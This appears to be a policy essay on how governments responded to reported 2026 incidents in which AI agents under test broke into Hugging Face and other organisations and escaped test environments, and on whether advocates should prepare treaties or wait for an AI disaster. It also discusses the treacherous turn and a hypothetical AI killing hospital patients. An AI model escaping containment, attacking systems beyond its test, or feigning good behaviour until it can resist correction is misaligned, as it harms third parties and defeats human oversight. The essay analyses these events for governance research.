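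After the 2004 tsunami, the closest parallel to a technology treaty was the Indian Ocean warning system, rather than the peace agreement in Aceh. The Pacific had had a warning system since the 1960s, and scientists had suggested one for the Indian Ocean before 2004, but governments had not built it because large tsunamis were rare there. The 2004 tsunami raised their estimate of the danger, and a warning system was fairly cheap and could be modeled on the Pacific's. In June 2005, within six months of the tsunami, governments agreed through UNESCO's oceanographic commission to set one up, though they created a coordinating body rather than a binding treaty.

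## Have the AI incidents of 2026 moved states toward agreement?

The main response to the AI incidents of 2026 has so far been a practical arrangement without a treaty, like the tsunami warning system. In September, about two months after the best-known incident, the United States and China agreed to create a channel for warning each other about dangerous AI events, but no published text binds either country.

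In July 2026, AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while the American company OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible. On 30 July a competitor, Anthropic, disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests. Meta and Google also reported that models had left their test environments and reached the internet without permission, according to *Foreign Affairs*, as translated into Russian by Minval Politika. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model entered closed parts of an Australian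 government portal for Medicare statistics in June, but that OpenAI found no evidence that individual records were accessed.

The 2026 incidents caused harm on a small scale. They were closer to the discovery of the ozone hole than to Chernobyl, because they mattered mostly for revealing that leading companies could not reliably keep agents inside a test.

The table lists the main responses and what existed before July.

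| Response | Does it bind states? | What existed before July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US–China AI dialogue and incident channel, 25 September | No | Official talks in 2024, a May 2026 agreement to resume them, published proposals for a channel |
| White House accord with six companies, 29 September | No, and it does not legally bind the companies | Government consultations with AI companies |
| Briefing of the UN Security Council, 23 September | No | Council meetings on AI since 2023 |
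| US–China understanding on military AI, 19 November | No, and it is not in writing | A 2024 statement on nuclear weapons |
| New York's law on advanced AI models, in effect from January 2027 | No, it binds developers | The finished law |

### Talks that were already planned

China and the United States held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, their presidents agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) reports that a second round never took place after Donald Trump returned to office in 2025. In May 2026, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Beijing and agreed to resume government talks on AI. China's foreign ministry confirmed this on 19 May, two months before the Hugging Face attack became public.

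The two governments had also set much of the diplomatic calendar beforehand. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the Beijing summit announced that Xi would visit Washington in the autumn. On 21 July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that officials planned to discuss AI before that visit. The article appeared five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack and one day after OpenAI traced it to its own agents. The governments had promised the talks in May, and they could hardly have conceived and arranged them in those five days.

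US and Chinese officials met in New York on 20 September, with Treasury secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side. Bessent told reporters they had picked up where they "left off in Beijing" (Mueller, 2026, *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit*). The Center for American Progress (2026) also described the talks as a follow-up to the May summit, though it mentioned a contradictory report about whether they would cover AI at all. The incidents therefore do not explain why the governments met, but they may have made the meeting harder to cancel.

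### Did the incidents add the warning channel?

The meeting could have gone ahead as planned and still produced something that nobody would have proposed without the incidents. The idea of a channel, though, was older than the incidents. By August 2025, an article in Lawfare, an American publication on security law, had suggested an AI hotline. By June 2026, *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, had called for a standing channel for AI incidents. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* was online by 11 July, the day the Hugging Face attack began, and noted that no such channel existed. But all three came from outside government, so they are weak evidence that the two governments were about to create one.

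Officials' explanations changed between May and September. In May, Bessent said the United States and China would set up a protocol to make sure "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". On 20 September, the United States proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The next day, Bessent listed both "uncontrollable agents" and non-state actors among the dangers to discuss, according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*.

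In the same interview, he said the Hugging Face attack was "the responsibility of the OpenAI management, not a bunch of agents", and that AI companies "can slow down anytime they want to". An official who blames a company's managers for an incident has less reason to want an international rule. He justified the channel on other grounds, saying that the two leading AI powers should be more open with each other.

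Bessent's new phrase about uncontrollable agents is weak evidence that the incidents shaped the proposal. Suppose the chance he would use it was 80% if the incidents had led to the channel, and 50% if the channel had been coming anyway. The phrase then multiplies the odds that the incidents mattered by only 1.6. The second figure has to be fairly high because people in both countries were already discussing the danger. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026), in *Ahead of Beijing*, describe travelling to China about two weeks before the May summit to talk about loss of control over AI. China's 2025 emergency plan had already listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

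The channel is also not meant to fix a fault that had just been exposed, as the 1963 hotline was. No known misunderstanding between Washington and Beijing followed the attack on Hugging Face, but the attack made one easier to imagine, because the agents broke into an organisation without any government ordering it. In September, American and Chinese security experts warned that if an AI system launched a military cyber operation, either government could have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

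Other events could have had the same effect. Before the May summit, Bessent spoke of "a step change in the power of one large language model", and Chinese specialists were worried about Anthropic's Mythos model. By July, the American government had pressed Anthropic to disable two models after a hacking incident linked to China. In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, Biddle (2026) points to a more direct danger from military AI. Even if historians find that fear of AI produced the channel, they will still have to show which event caused the fear.

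### Trade, summits and company lobbying

The same officials were also negotiating over trade. A truce in the tariff war between the two countries was due to end on 10 November, and each side had a reason to make Xi's visit a success. The official Chinese account of the New York meeting, carried in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), had several sentences on trade and one on AI. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported that the channel was one item in a summit package that included lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction and Chinese purchases of American coal.

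Trade and the summit calendar explain very well why the agreement came in late September and why the Treasury secretary negotiated it. They also help explain why China accepted within a week a proposal its officials had not publicly discussed. They explain less well why the two sides chose a channel for incidents rather than a research exchange or another round of talks. One possible reason is that the two governments were already working on military crisis communications, which they agreed to accelerate at the same summit, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

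RMF24's *USA chce wspólnego systemu ostrzegania o incydentach AI z Chinami*, a Polish report on the New York meeting, noted that industry leaders had also been urging governments to talk to China about slowing AI development. Like DuPont in the ozone talks, an AI company that limits itself may want its competitors to face the same limits. But China's foreign ministry dismissed the appeals as "fear-mongering", according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*, and the September agreement does not slow AI development. Lobbying is therefore a poor explanation of what the governments agreed, though it may have helped keep AI on the agenda. It is also not fully separate from the incidents, which gave the companies a reason to lobby.

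### What the November meeting produced

The US and Chinese governments had promised another exchange on AI by November. On 10 November, Bessent said a summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to share ways of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, no public statement had specified who would staff the incident channel, which incidents would count, or what either side should do after a warning.

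Trump and Xi met on 19 November. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. It is unclear whether officials also held a separate session of the dialogue.

The main result became public the next day, when Bessent said in a television interview that the presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included this. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI.) China's state news agency quoted a more general statement by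 Xi, that the countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control" (reproduced in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Neither government has explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons explains the November understanding better than the break-ins do. The understanding extends that statement's principle to other major military operations, and none of the companies' incidents involved a military decision. Rivalry over AI also continued. The United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips three days before the presidents met.

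### Companies, the UN and national laws

On 29 September, six technology companies signed the White House accord, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, and no other government is a party. The Associated Press (2026) described the accord in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

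This accord also built on earlier work. In May, Bessent had disclosed that the government was consulting Google and OpenAI about when they would release new models, and by 21 July it was discussing voluntary safety standards with AI companies. The incidents may have affected the content of the accord, because outside auditors are an obvious remedy when companies cannot control their own tests. Drafts of the voluntary standards from June would show whether they already included auditors.

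The accord was also compatible with Trump's refusal to accept international limits. In Shenzhen he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", but added that "we have to watch it".

The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September. The Council had held its first meeting on AI in July 2023, and the General Assembly had created a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI in August 2025. The Council could impose binding duties on every state, as it did after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but the United States and China can each veto such a resolution, and neither has asked for one.

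New legal duties for AI developers were not responses to the incidents. New York's law on advanced models takes effect in January 2027, but the state had finished it by April 2026. An amendment to the European Union's AI law entered into force on 27 July, 11 days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, but it postponed duties on high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028. Members of the US Congress were already discussing safety legislation in July, and in late November Representative Yassamin Ansari was still asking how many more warnings lawmakers would need before they acted.

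### What the evidence supports so far

The strongest evidence that the incidents had an effect is the content of the September agreement. The meeting would have happened anyway, but no official is known to have proposed before the incidents that the two governments notify each other. Laplace's rule gives a rough starting point for estimating when they would have agreed to this without the incidents. By July 2026, the two countries had gone about 2.2 years since their first AI talks without a notification channel. The chance of another 1.5 years without one, to the end of 2027, was (2.2 + 1) / (2.2 + 1.5 + 1), or 68%, leaving a 32% chance of getting one. The renewed talks, the published proposals and the four presidential meetings planned for 2026 suggest a higher figure, perhaps 60%. The incidents may therefore have brought the channel forward by a year or so, but there is only a weak case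 that it would never have existed without them.

The best evidence would be an American agenda for the September talks written between 19 May and 15 July. If it included a notification channel, the attack on Hugging Face did not introduce the idea. If it covered only terrorists and criminals who might obtain AI models, the incidents probably changed what the United States asked for. Chinese papers would be just as useful, particularly those of Liao Min, the deputy finance minister. He was involved in setting up the talks in May, according to Digital Watch's *US and China reportedly weigh AI risk talks ahead of leaders’ summit*. If the Chinese papers discuss tariffs and chips at length but barely mention the incidents, China probably accepted the channel as part of a trade package.

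The treaties that followed Lockerbie and the *Torrey Canyon* each took more than two years, so it is too early to treat the absence of a treaty as evidence that the 2026 incidents had no effect. A better early sign would be a mandate to negotiate binding rules, and there is none between the United States and China. Specialists disagree about whether one is desirable. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* objects to approaching the dialogue as if it were an arms control negotiation. It contrasts this with the view of Chris McGuire, a former American official, that the talks should aim for some limits on what both countries develop. If the dialogue is only for managing crises, it could achieve its purpose without leading to a treaty.

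### Were the incidents too small to be a test?

The *Foreign Affairs* article argues that the incidents are unlikely to produce the lasting political pressure that strict oversight would need, because they are remote from most people's lives and have not caused large-scale harm. It argues that AI has not yet had a moment like the use of nuclear weapons in 1945, when fear led to political action. If that is right, the weak response of 2026 is little guide to what governments would do after a real disaster.

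The argument is plausible, but an event can matter even if it does little harm. The ozone hole, for example, probably led to stricter limits on CFCs even though it had no known victims. The break-ins also gave governments new information about a danger. If governments learned that agents can escape from tests and attack strangers, and still did not seek binding rules, that is modest evidence about how they respond to such information when there are no mass casualties.

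The nationality of the victims may matter as much as their number. In the best-known attack, both the victim and the company whose agents attacked it were American. None of the disclosed incidents is known to have harmed China, whose consent any serious agreement would need. As Bhopal suggests, harm confined to one country gives other governments less reason to negotiate. The Medicare case crossed a border, but it is not known to have exposed patient data, and Australia could not have negotiated limits for the two leading AI powers.

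## What does the answer imply for waiting for an AI disaster?

Some people who want international limits on AI expect a larger disaster to bring about the agreement that the incidents of 2026 did not. They could reasonably wait until then to work on an agreement if disasters can create one without earlier preparation, but not if disasters mostly help governments adopt what somebody has already prepared. Writers on AI warning shots also disagree about whether governments could act without a disaster, and whether a suitable one will come in time.

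### Could governments agree without one?

In March 2026 the British foreign-policy institute Chatham House published *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), which argues that governments probably could not agree on limits to AI without a crisis. According to the paper, the United States has no incentive to restrain its AI industry by treaty when it can regulate at home if it chooses, and China cannot accept checks that would let outsiders examine confidential models and training methods. Smaller powers care more about access to the technology than about limiting it. A crisis could break the deadlock by making inaction worse for governments than coordination, and by weakening the people who would normally block a decision.

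They do not recommend waiting. They call their approach "explicitly second-best", and they think preparation before a crisis largely determines whether governments adopt good rules after it. Their most successful case is the financial crisis of 2007–08, when all the large economies suffered at once, regulators understood how the losses spread, and central banks and the G20 already existed. Their second case is WannaCry, malicious software that in May 2017 locked more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It led Britain to reorganise its cyber defences but produced little international governance. In their third case, COVID-19, governments quarrelled over the origin of the virus and competed for vaccines.

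These cases support the claim about preparation better than the claim that a crisis is necessary. None of the three quickly produced a binding treaty. Basel III, the bank capital rules that followed the financial crisis, is a set of standards that national regulators adopt. The UN norms on cyberspace that the paper connects with WannaCry date from 2015, two years before the attack. The records do not support the paper's claim that Cold War tensions had blocked the nuclear accident conventions before Chernobyl.

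Governments have also reached agreements without a disaster. Wilkinson and colleagues cite the 2016 Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, which phases down hydrofluorocarbons (gases that replaced CFCs), to show the value of a ready-made text. A full American-led draft existed years before other governments were ready to accept it, and the paper names no disaster that changed their minds. But strict limits on AI would require rival powers to give up a technology that each considers essential to its position in the world, which the Kigali Amendment did not do.

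*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, calls for a halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost every mental task. *Will there be warning shots?* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025), an online supplement to the book, argues that governments already have enough evidence to act, and that a new algorithm or some social effect of AI might change people's minds without a disaster. A danger that could kill everyone also gives politicians a personal reason to act that an oil spill does not.

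American politics in September 2026 gave this view a little support. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that some members of Congress were "jolted awake" by a researcher resigning from Anthropic, who had warned that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. But the attack on Hugging Face had become public only eight weeks earlier, and his warnings may have mattered less without it. A national bill also doesn't need China's consent, as an international agreement on AI would.

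### Would people draw the right conclusion?

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a clear disaster would help much. They believe a superintelligence acting against people would not make a clumsy mistake that let people stop it, so any disaster humanity survives would come from a weaker system. People might not connect that disaster with superintelligence. If a terrorist used AI to design a biological weapon, AI companies could say the world needed better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked a model into helping, the companies could say a more intelligent model would have noticed the trick. The disaster would then speed up the development that Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop.

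Their argument depends on the disputed premise that an escaped superintelligence would defeat humanity almost at once. If systems become dangerous more gradually, one could do serious damage in a failed attempt to escape control. That would be much better evidence of the larger danger than a terrorist attack.

Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to pause advanced AI development, expects confusion even about the immediate cause of an AI disaster. Elmore's *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* describes a hypothetical AI system that controls the machines in intensive care wards. The system calculates that costs and suffering would be lowest if the patients were dead, and kills several thousand of them. The news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty software update. By the time investigators find the real cause, many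 people have settled on a different explanation or stopped following the story.

Elmore thinks a warning works only on people who already know what such an event would mean and what to do about it. Her example is her own reaction to OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. She had spent years thinking about whether machines could learn to use language as people do, so she saw at once that AI was advancing much faster than she had assumed. Within months she had left her job in another field and started PauseAI US.

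Even if investigators correctly explained an AI disaster, negotiators might not know what a treaty should restrict. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast AI with the fire that killed three astronauts in the Apollo 1 spacecraft in 1967. Engineers understood every component and traced the fire to a probable source, a damaged wire near a leaking coolant pipe in a cabin filled with pure oxygen. AI companies cannot examine a model this way, because they train it instead of designing each part. When a model misbehaves, they retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare. Negotiators could ban CFCs because scientists knew which chemicals to suspect. After an AI disaster, they might have to restrict something cruder, such as the amount of computation developers use.

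COVID-19 is Yudkowsky and Soares's main example of a wasted warning. Before the pandemic, some specialists wanted to stop experiments that make viruses more infectious or more deadly. Nobody has established whether a laboratory accident caused the pandemic, but they think even a small chance that one did should have been enough to end the riskiest work. In August 2025 they found that this research was continuing largely without restrictions worldwide, and that the issue had become more partisan. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because an AI disaster with a proven cause would put more pressure on governments than a disputed theory about a laboratory.

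People who are prepared can also use a shock for a purpose it had little to do with. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which some American officials had already wanted to remove. Politicians might similarly use an accident with a weak AI system to ban superintelligence, if they had a plan ready. But companies and armed forces will have plans of their own, which makes the precedent less encouraging.

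The post *Preparing for a warning shot* predicts some partial or ambiguous signals before any AI catastrophe and describes preparation to interpret them as a neglected part of AI safety. It does not claim that warnings are likely or that they would be sufficient.

### The odds of waiting and of preparing

Invented numbers show how much depends on these disagreements. Call a disaster "usable" if it happens while there is still time to act, people connect it with AI, and the states whose consent matters see it as their problem. Suppose that the chance of a usable disaster is 50%. If one happens, states reach an agreement 10% of the time without groundwork and 50% of the time with it. If none happens, they agree 5% of the time with groundwork and never without it. The chances of an agreement are then:

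waiting = 0.5 × 0.10 = 5%

preparing = (0.5 × 0.50) + (0.5 × 0.05) = 27.5%

Each row below the first changes one of these assumptions.

| Assumption | Waiting | Preparing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 5% | 27.5% | 22.5 points |
| Disasters can create agreements from nothing (40% agree without groundwork) | 20% | 27.5% | 7.5 points |
| A usable disaster is unlikely (10% chance) | 1% | 9.5% | 8.5 points |
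| Governments can often act without a disaster (30% agree with groundwork alone) | 5% | 40% | 35 points |
| The groundwork leaves the main dispute open (only 15% agree after a disaster) | 5% | 10% | 5 points |

Preparation comes out ahead in every row partly because the example leaves out the resources it uses. People who believe the second row should do other work instead, such as research that makes AI safer, if that work is worth more than 7.5 points. On the starting numbers, the other work would have to be worth much more.

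Past treaties suggest that which of the first two rows applies depends on the kind of agreement people want. After the *Torrey Canyon* and Lockerbie, governments wrote treaties without an existing draft, but these covered narrow subjects with fairly cheap remedies. A duty to report AI accidents to other countries is similar, so a 40% chance without groundwork is believable. A limit on how powerful AI systems may become would be broad and very expensive, so even 10% may be too high.

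The last row describes drafts like the UN's general convention against terrorism, which add little because they leave the hardest question open.

### How much groundwork exists for AI?

Most of the groundwork in the following table comes from the survey by Wilkinson and colleagues.

| Groundwork | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed science | An international safety report with contributors from more than 30 countries, meetings of scientists from the United States, China and elsewhere, and a UN scientific panel | Agreement on how large the danger is, and independent access to companies' evidence |
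| Technical bodies | A network of government AI safety institutes that test models together | Formal powers in an emergency |
| A place to negotiate | The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the US–China dialogue | An expert organisation that both powers trust to run negotiations |
| Treaty text | A published draft from 2023, written outside government | A text that the United States and China have negotiated |
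| Verification | Ideas for chips that report how people use them, and for outside monitoring of models | Working tools on a large scale, and consent to inspections |
| An industrial substitute | Nothing like the replacements for CFCs | A way for companies to earn as much from systems that a treaty would allow |

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) shows how far a treaty can be drafted without governments. Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, proposed that states prohibit any AI system that takes more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to develop and regulate those above 10²¹, for example by requiring outside audits. States would also have to declare where they keep large numbers of advanced chips and practise stopping a dangerous project quickly.

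Miotti's draft is much less definite about how anyone would check compliance, the question most likely to stop a treaty. States would promise to negotiate both a protocol for independent investigators and the creation of an international agency. Disagreement over inspections blocked a complete nuclear test ban, and Wilkinson and colleagues identify outside access as something China cannot accept.

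The draft's numbers would also go out of date. Suppose better methods halve the computation needed for a given result every year. After three years, developers could use 10²⁴ operations to build a system that once took eight times as many. To keep the same systems out of reach, governments would have to lower the limit to an eighth of its original value. Miotti provides for yearly reviews for this reason, but if a disaster came ten years after a draft was written, the draft would need new limits before anyone could use it.

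One of the draft's smaller articles creates a hotline for AI emergencies. It resembles the incident channel that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026, although there is no evidence that they took the idea from Miotti. The 1963 hotline also began as a minor clause in much larger plans. So parts of an ambitious draft may be more useful than the whole, if negotiators can separate them.

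Wilkinson and colleagues recommend preparing texts in this modular form. States would agree beforehand on the scope, the main duties and how to manage compliance, and would adapt other parts to the crisis. They also want states to agree on "red lines", levels or types of AI risk that nobody should accept, so that crossing one would trigger a response. More than 300 scientists, policymakers and other experts called for such lines in September 2025. Wilkinson and colleagues add that drafting is easier in calm times because governments can postpone hard questions about enforcement, sovereignty and who bears the burden. Postponing them may produce a text sooner, but similar questions have kept other texts from becoming treaties.

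The safety institutes now mostly advise and monitor risks, though they already have agreements with leading companies that let them examine models. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to give the institutes formal duties in a crisis. The institutes could then help with the problem Elmore describes by quickly establishing whether AI caused an accident.

International reports and panels show that scientists from many countries are willing to work together, but not that they agree on the danger. Nothing in AI yet matches the proof that the Ozone Trends Panel gave in 1988. Researchers are still debating how to find out what happens inside a model, and companies control most of the tests.

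The lack of a substitute for general AI systems may be the largest difference from the ozone talks. DuPont could support a limit on CFCs and hope to sell a replacement for the same refrigerators. AI systems built for a single task, such as finding new medicines, might replace some uses of general ones. But companies are competing to build systems that can do almost any work, and governments want the most capable ones for military and economic power. Still, most CFC substitutes were not ready before the treaty either, and a modest first limit on AI could similarly encourage companies to invest in systems that comply with it.

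### Too late, too fast, or the start of a race

Even the fastest treaties may be too slow. If irreversible harm followed the first unmistakable AI disaster within a year, only an agreement as quick as the conventions after Chernobyl would come in time, and its negotiators would need existing texts to work from.

A warning may also never come. Some AI theorists expect a dangerous model to behave well until it is powerful enough to resist correction, an idea known as the treacherous turn. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, point out that a plan to exploit accidents is useless in that case. They add that companies could dismiss a small accident as a technical fault, while a very large one might leave nothing to save. Only some of the disasters that could happen would therefore help, which is a reason to take the third row of the first table seriously.

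A shock can also start a race. The post *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* gives the example of Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in October 1957. Americans feared that a country able to put a satellite in orbit could also put nuclear warheads there. Within a year, Congress passed a law that put billions of dollars into education, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's yearly budget had tripled.

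Sputnik harmed nobody and showed that a rival was ahead, so Americans had more reason to catch up than to negotiate. An AI system that broke into a well-defended military network could have the same effect, because every government would want such a system. Accidents that hurt both the United States and China are more likely to lead to talks. Wilkinson and colleagues likewise expect the best results when a crisis harms all the major powers equally. Advocates cannot choose which kind of event happens, but they can arrange in advance for the two governments to share evidence, which would make it harder for either to mistake an accident for a rival's success.

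A treaty written in a hurry may be a bad one. The conventions after Chernobyl left out joint emergency planning and compensation. After the financial crisis, rich countries wrote most of the new rules, and poorer countries had little influence. A frightened government might also take emergency powers over AI and keep them, so Wilkinson and colleagues want courts and transparency rules to limit such powers. These dangers are reasons to settle a treaty's contents before a disaster, since governments in a crisis will probably adopt something.

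Preparation may go to waste. On the starting numbers, it fails to produce an agreement 72.5% of the time, and 95% of the time without a usable disaster. Governments will probably ignore a draft that took years to write. Some of the work would be useful even without a treaty. An institute that can investigate AI accidents would help a government that never joins one, and a channel between Washington and Beijing could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. This kind of groundwork is less likely to be wasted than treaty articles that depend on a shock.

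### Is it wrong to hope for a disaster?

Some people hope for a small AI disaster, usually because they think it could prevent a much larger one. John Sherman, an American journalist, has said he hoped for a warning shot within the year, in which something bad would happen and AI would undeniably be the cause. The Center for AI Safety's *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement* announced that he would lead the non-profit's effort to make AI risk a subject of everyday conversation, but he no longer holds that post.

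Elmore calls this attitude callous. She thinks that looking for the benefits of failure distracts people from her aim of preventing disasters. She also rejects the practical case, because the conversations and petitions that would prepare the public for a disaster are the same ones campaigners need even if no disaster happens. A commenter on her post suggested hoping for "windows of opportunity", which need not involve any harm. Elmore agreed with the commenter's practical suggestions, such as keeping policy proposals ready, and said they were compatible with her argument.

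Deciding to let accidents happen can make a disaster more likely, unlike privately hoping for one. According to Sterri and Skjelbred, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest that it might be better to allow AI accidents and use them to win support for a ban on dangerous research. On this view, preventing small accidents may be harmful, because without them the public sees no reason to worry. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that nobody has shown it is permissible to make serious harm more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come or may not be necessary.

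With the invented numbers, raising the chance of a usable disaster by ten percentage points without groundwork raises the chance of an agreement by only one point. Anyone who accepts that trade accepts ten disasters, on average, for each additional agreement. With groundwork, the same increase raises the chance of an agreement by 4.5 points, which is still more than two disasters for each additional agreement.

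The worry about preventing accidents has some merit if disasters can create agreements from nothing. Suppose the people who prepare also prevent accidents, reducing the chance of a usable disaster from 50% to 30%. Their chance of an agreement falls from 27.5% to 18.5%, slightly below the 20% that waiting gives in the second row. But they have also prevented a good deal of harm, which was the agreement's purpose. With the starting numbers, they still have a better chance of an agreement than if they had waited, unless they prevent every usable disaster.

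Sterri and Skjelbred propose using job losses instead of accidents. They expect rapid automation to unite workers in many countries against advanced AI, and they think it would be harder to dismiss as a technical fault than an accident would be. They suggest that supporters might, for a time, oppose measures that slow automation or soften its effects. They admit that the plan is "ethically dubious" and that mass unemployment could bring authoritarian governments to power or increase the risk of war. The plan may also fail to produce a treaty, because governments can respond to unemployment with taxes and benefits at home, and a country that expects to gain from AI may prefer that to an international ban.

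People who did nothing to stop an accident will find it hard to persuade anyone of its lessons afterwards, as Sterri and Skjelbred acknowledge. This is a practical reason to keep preventing accidents.
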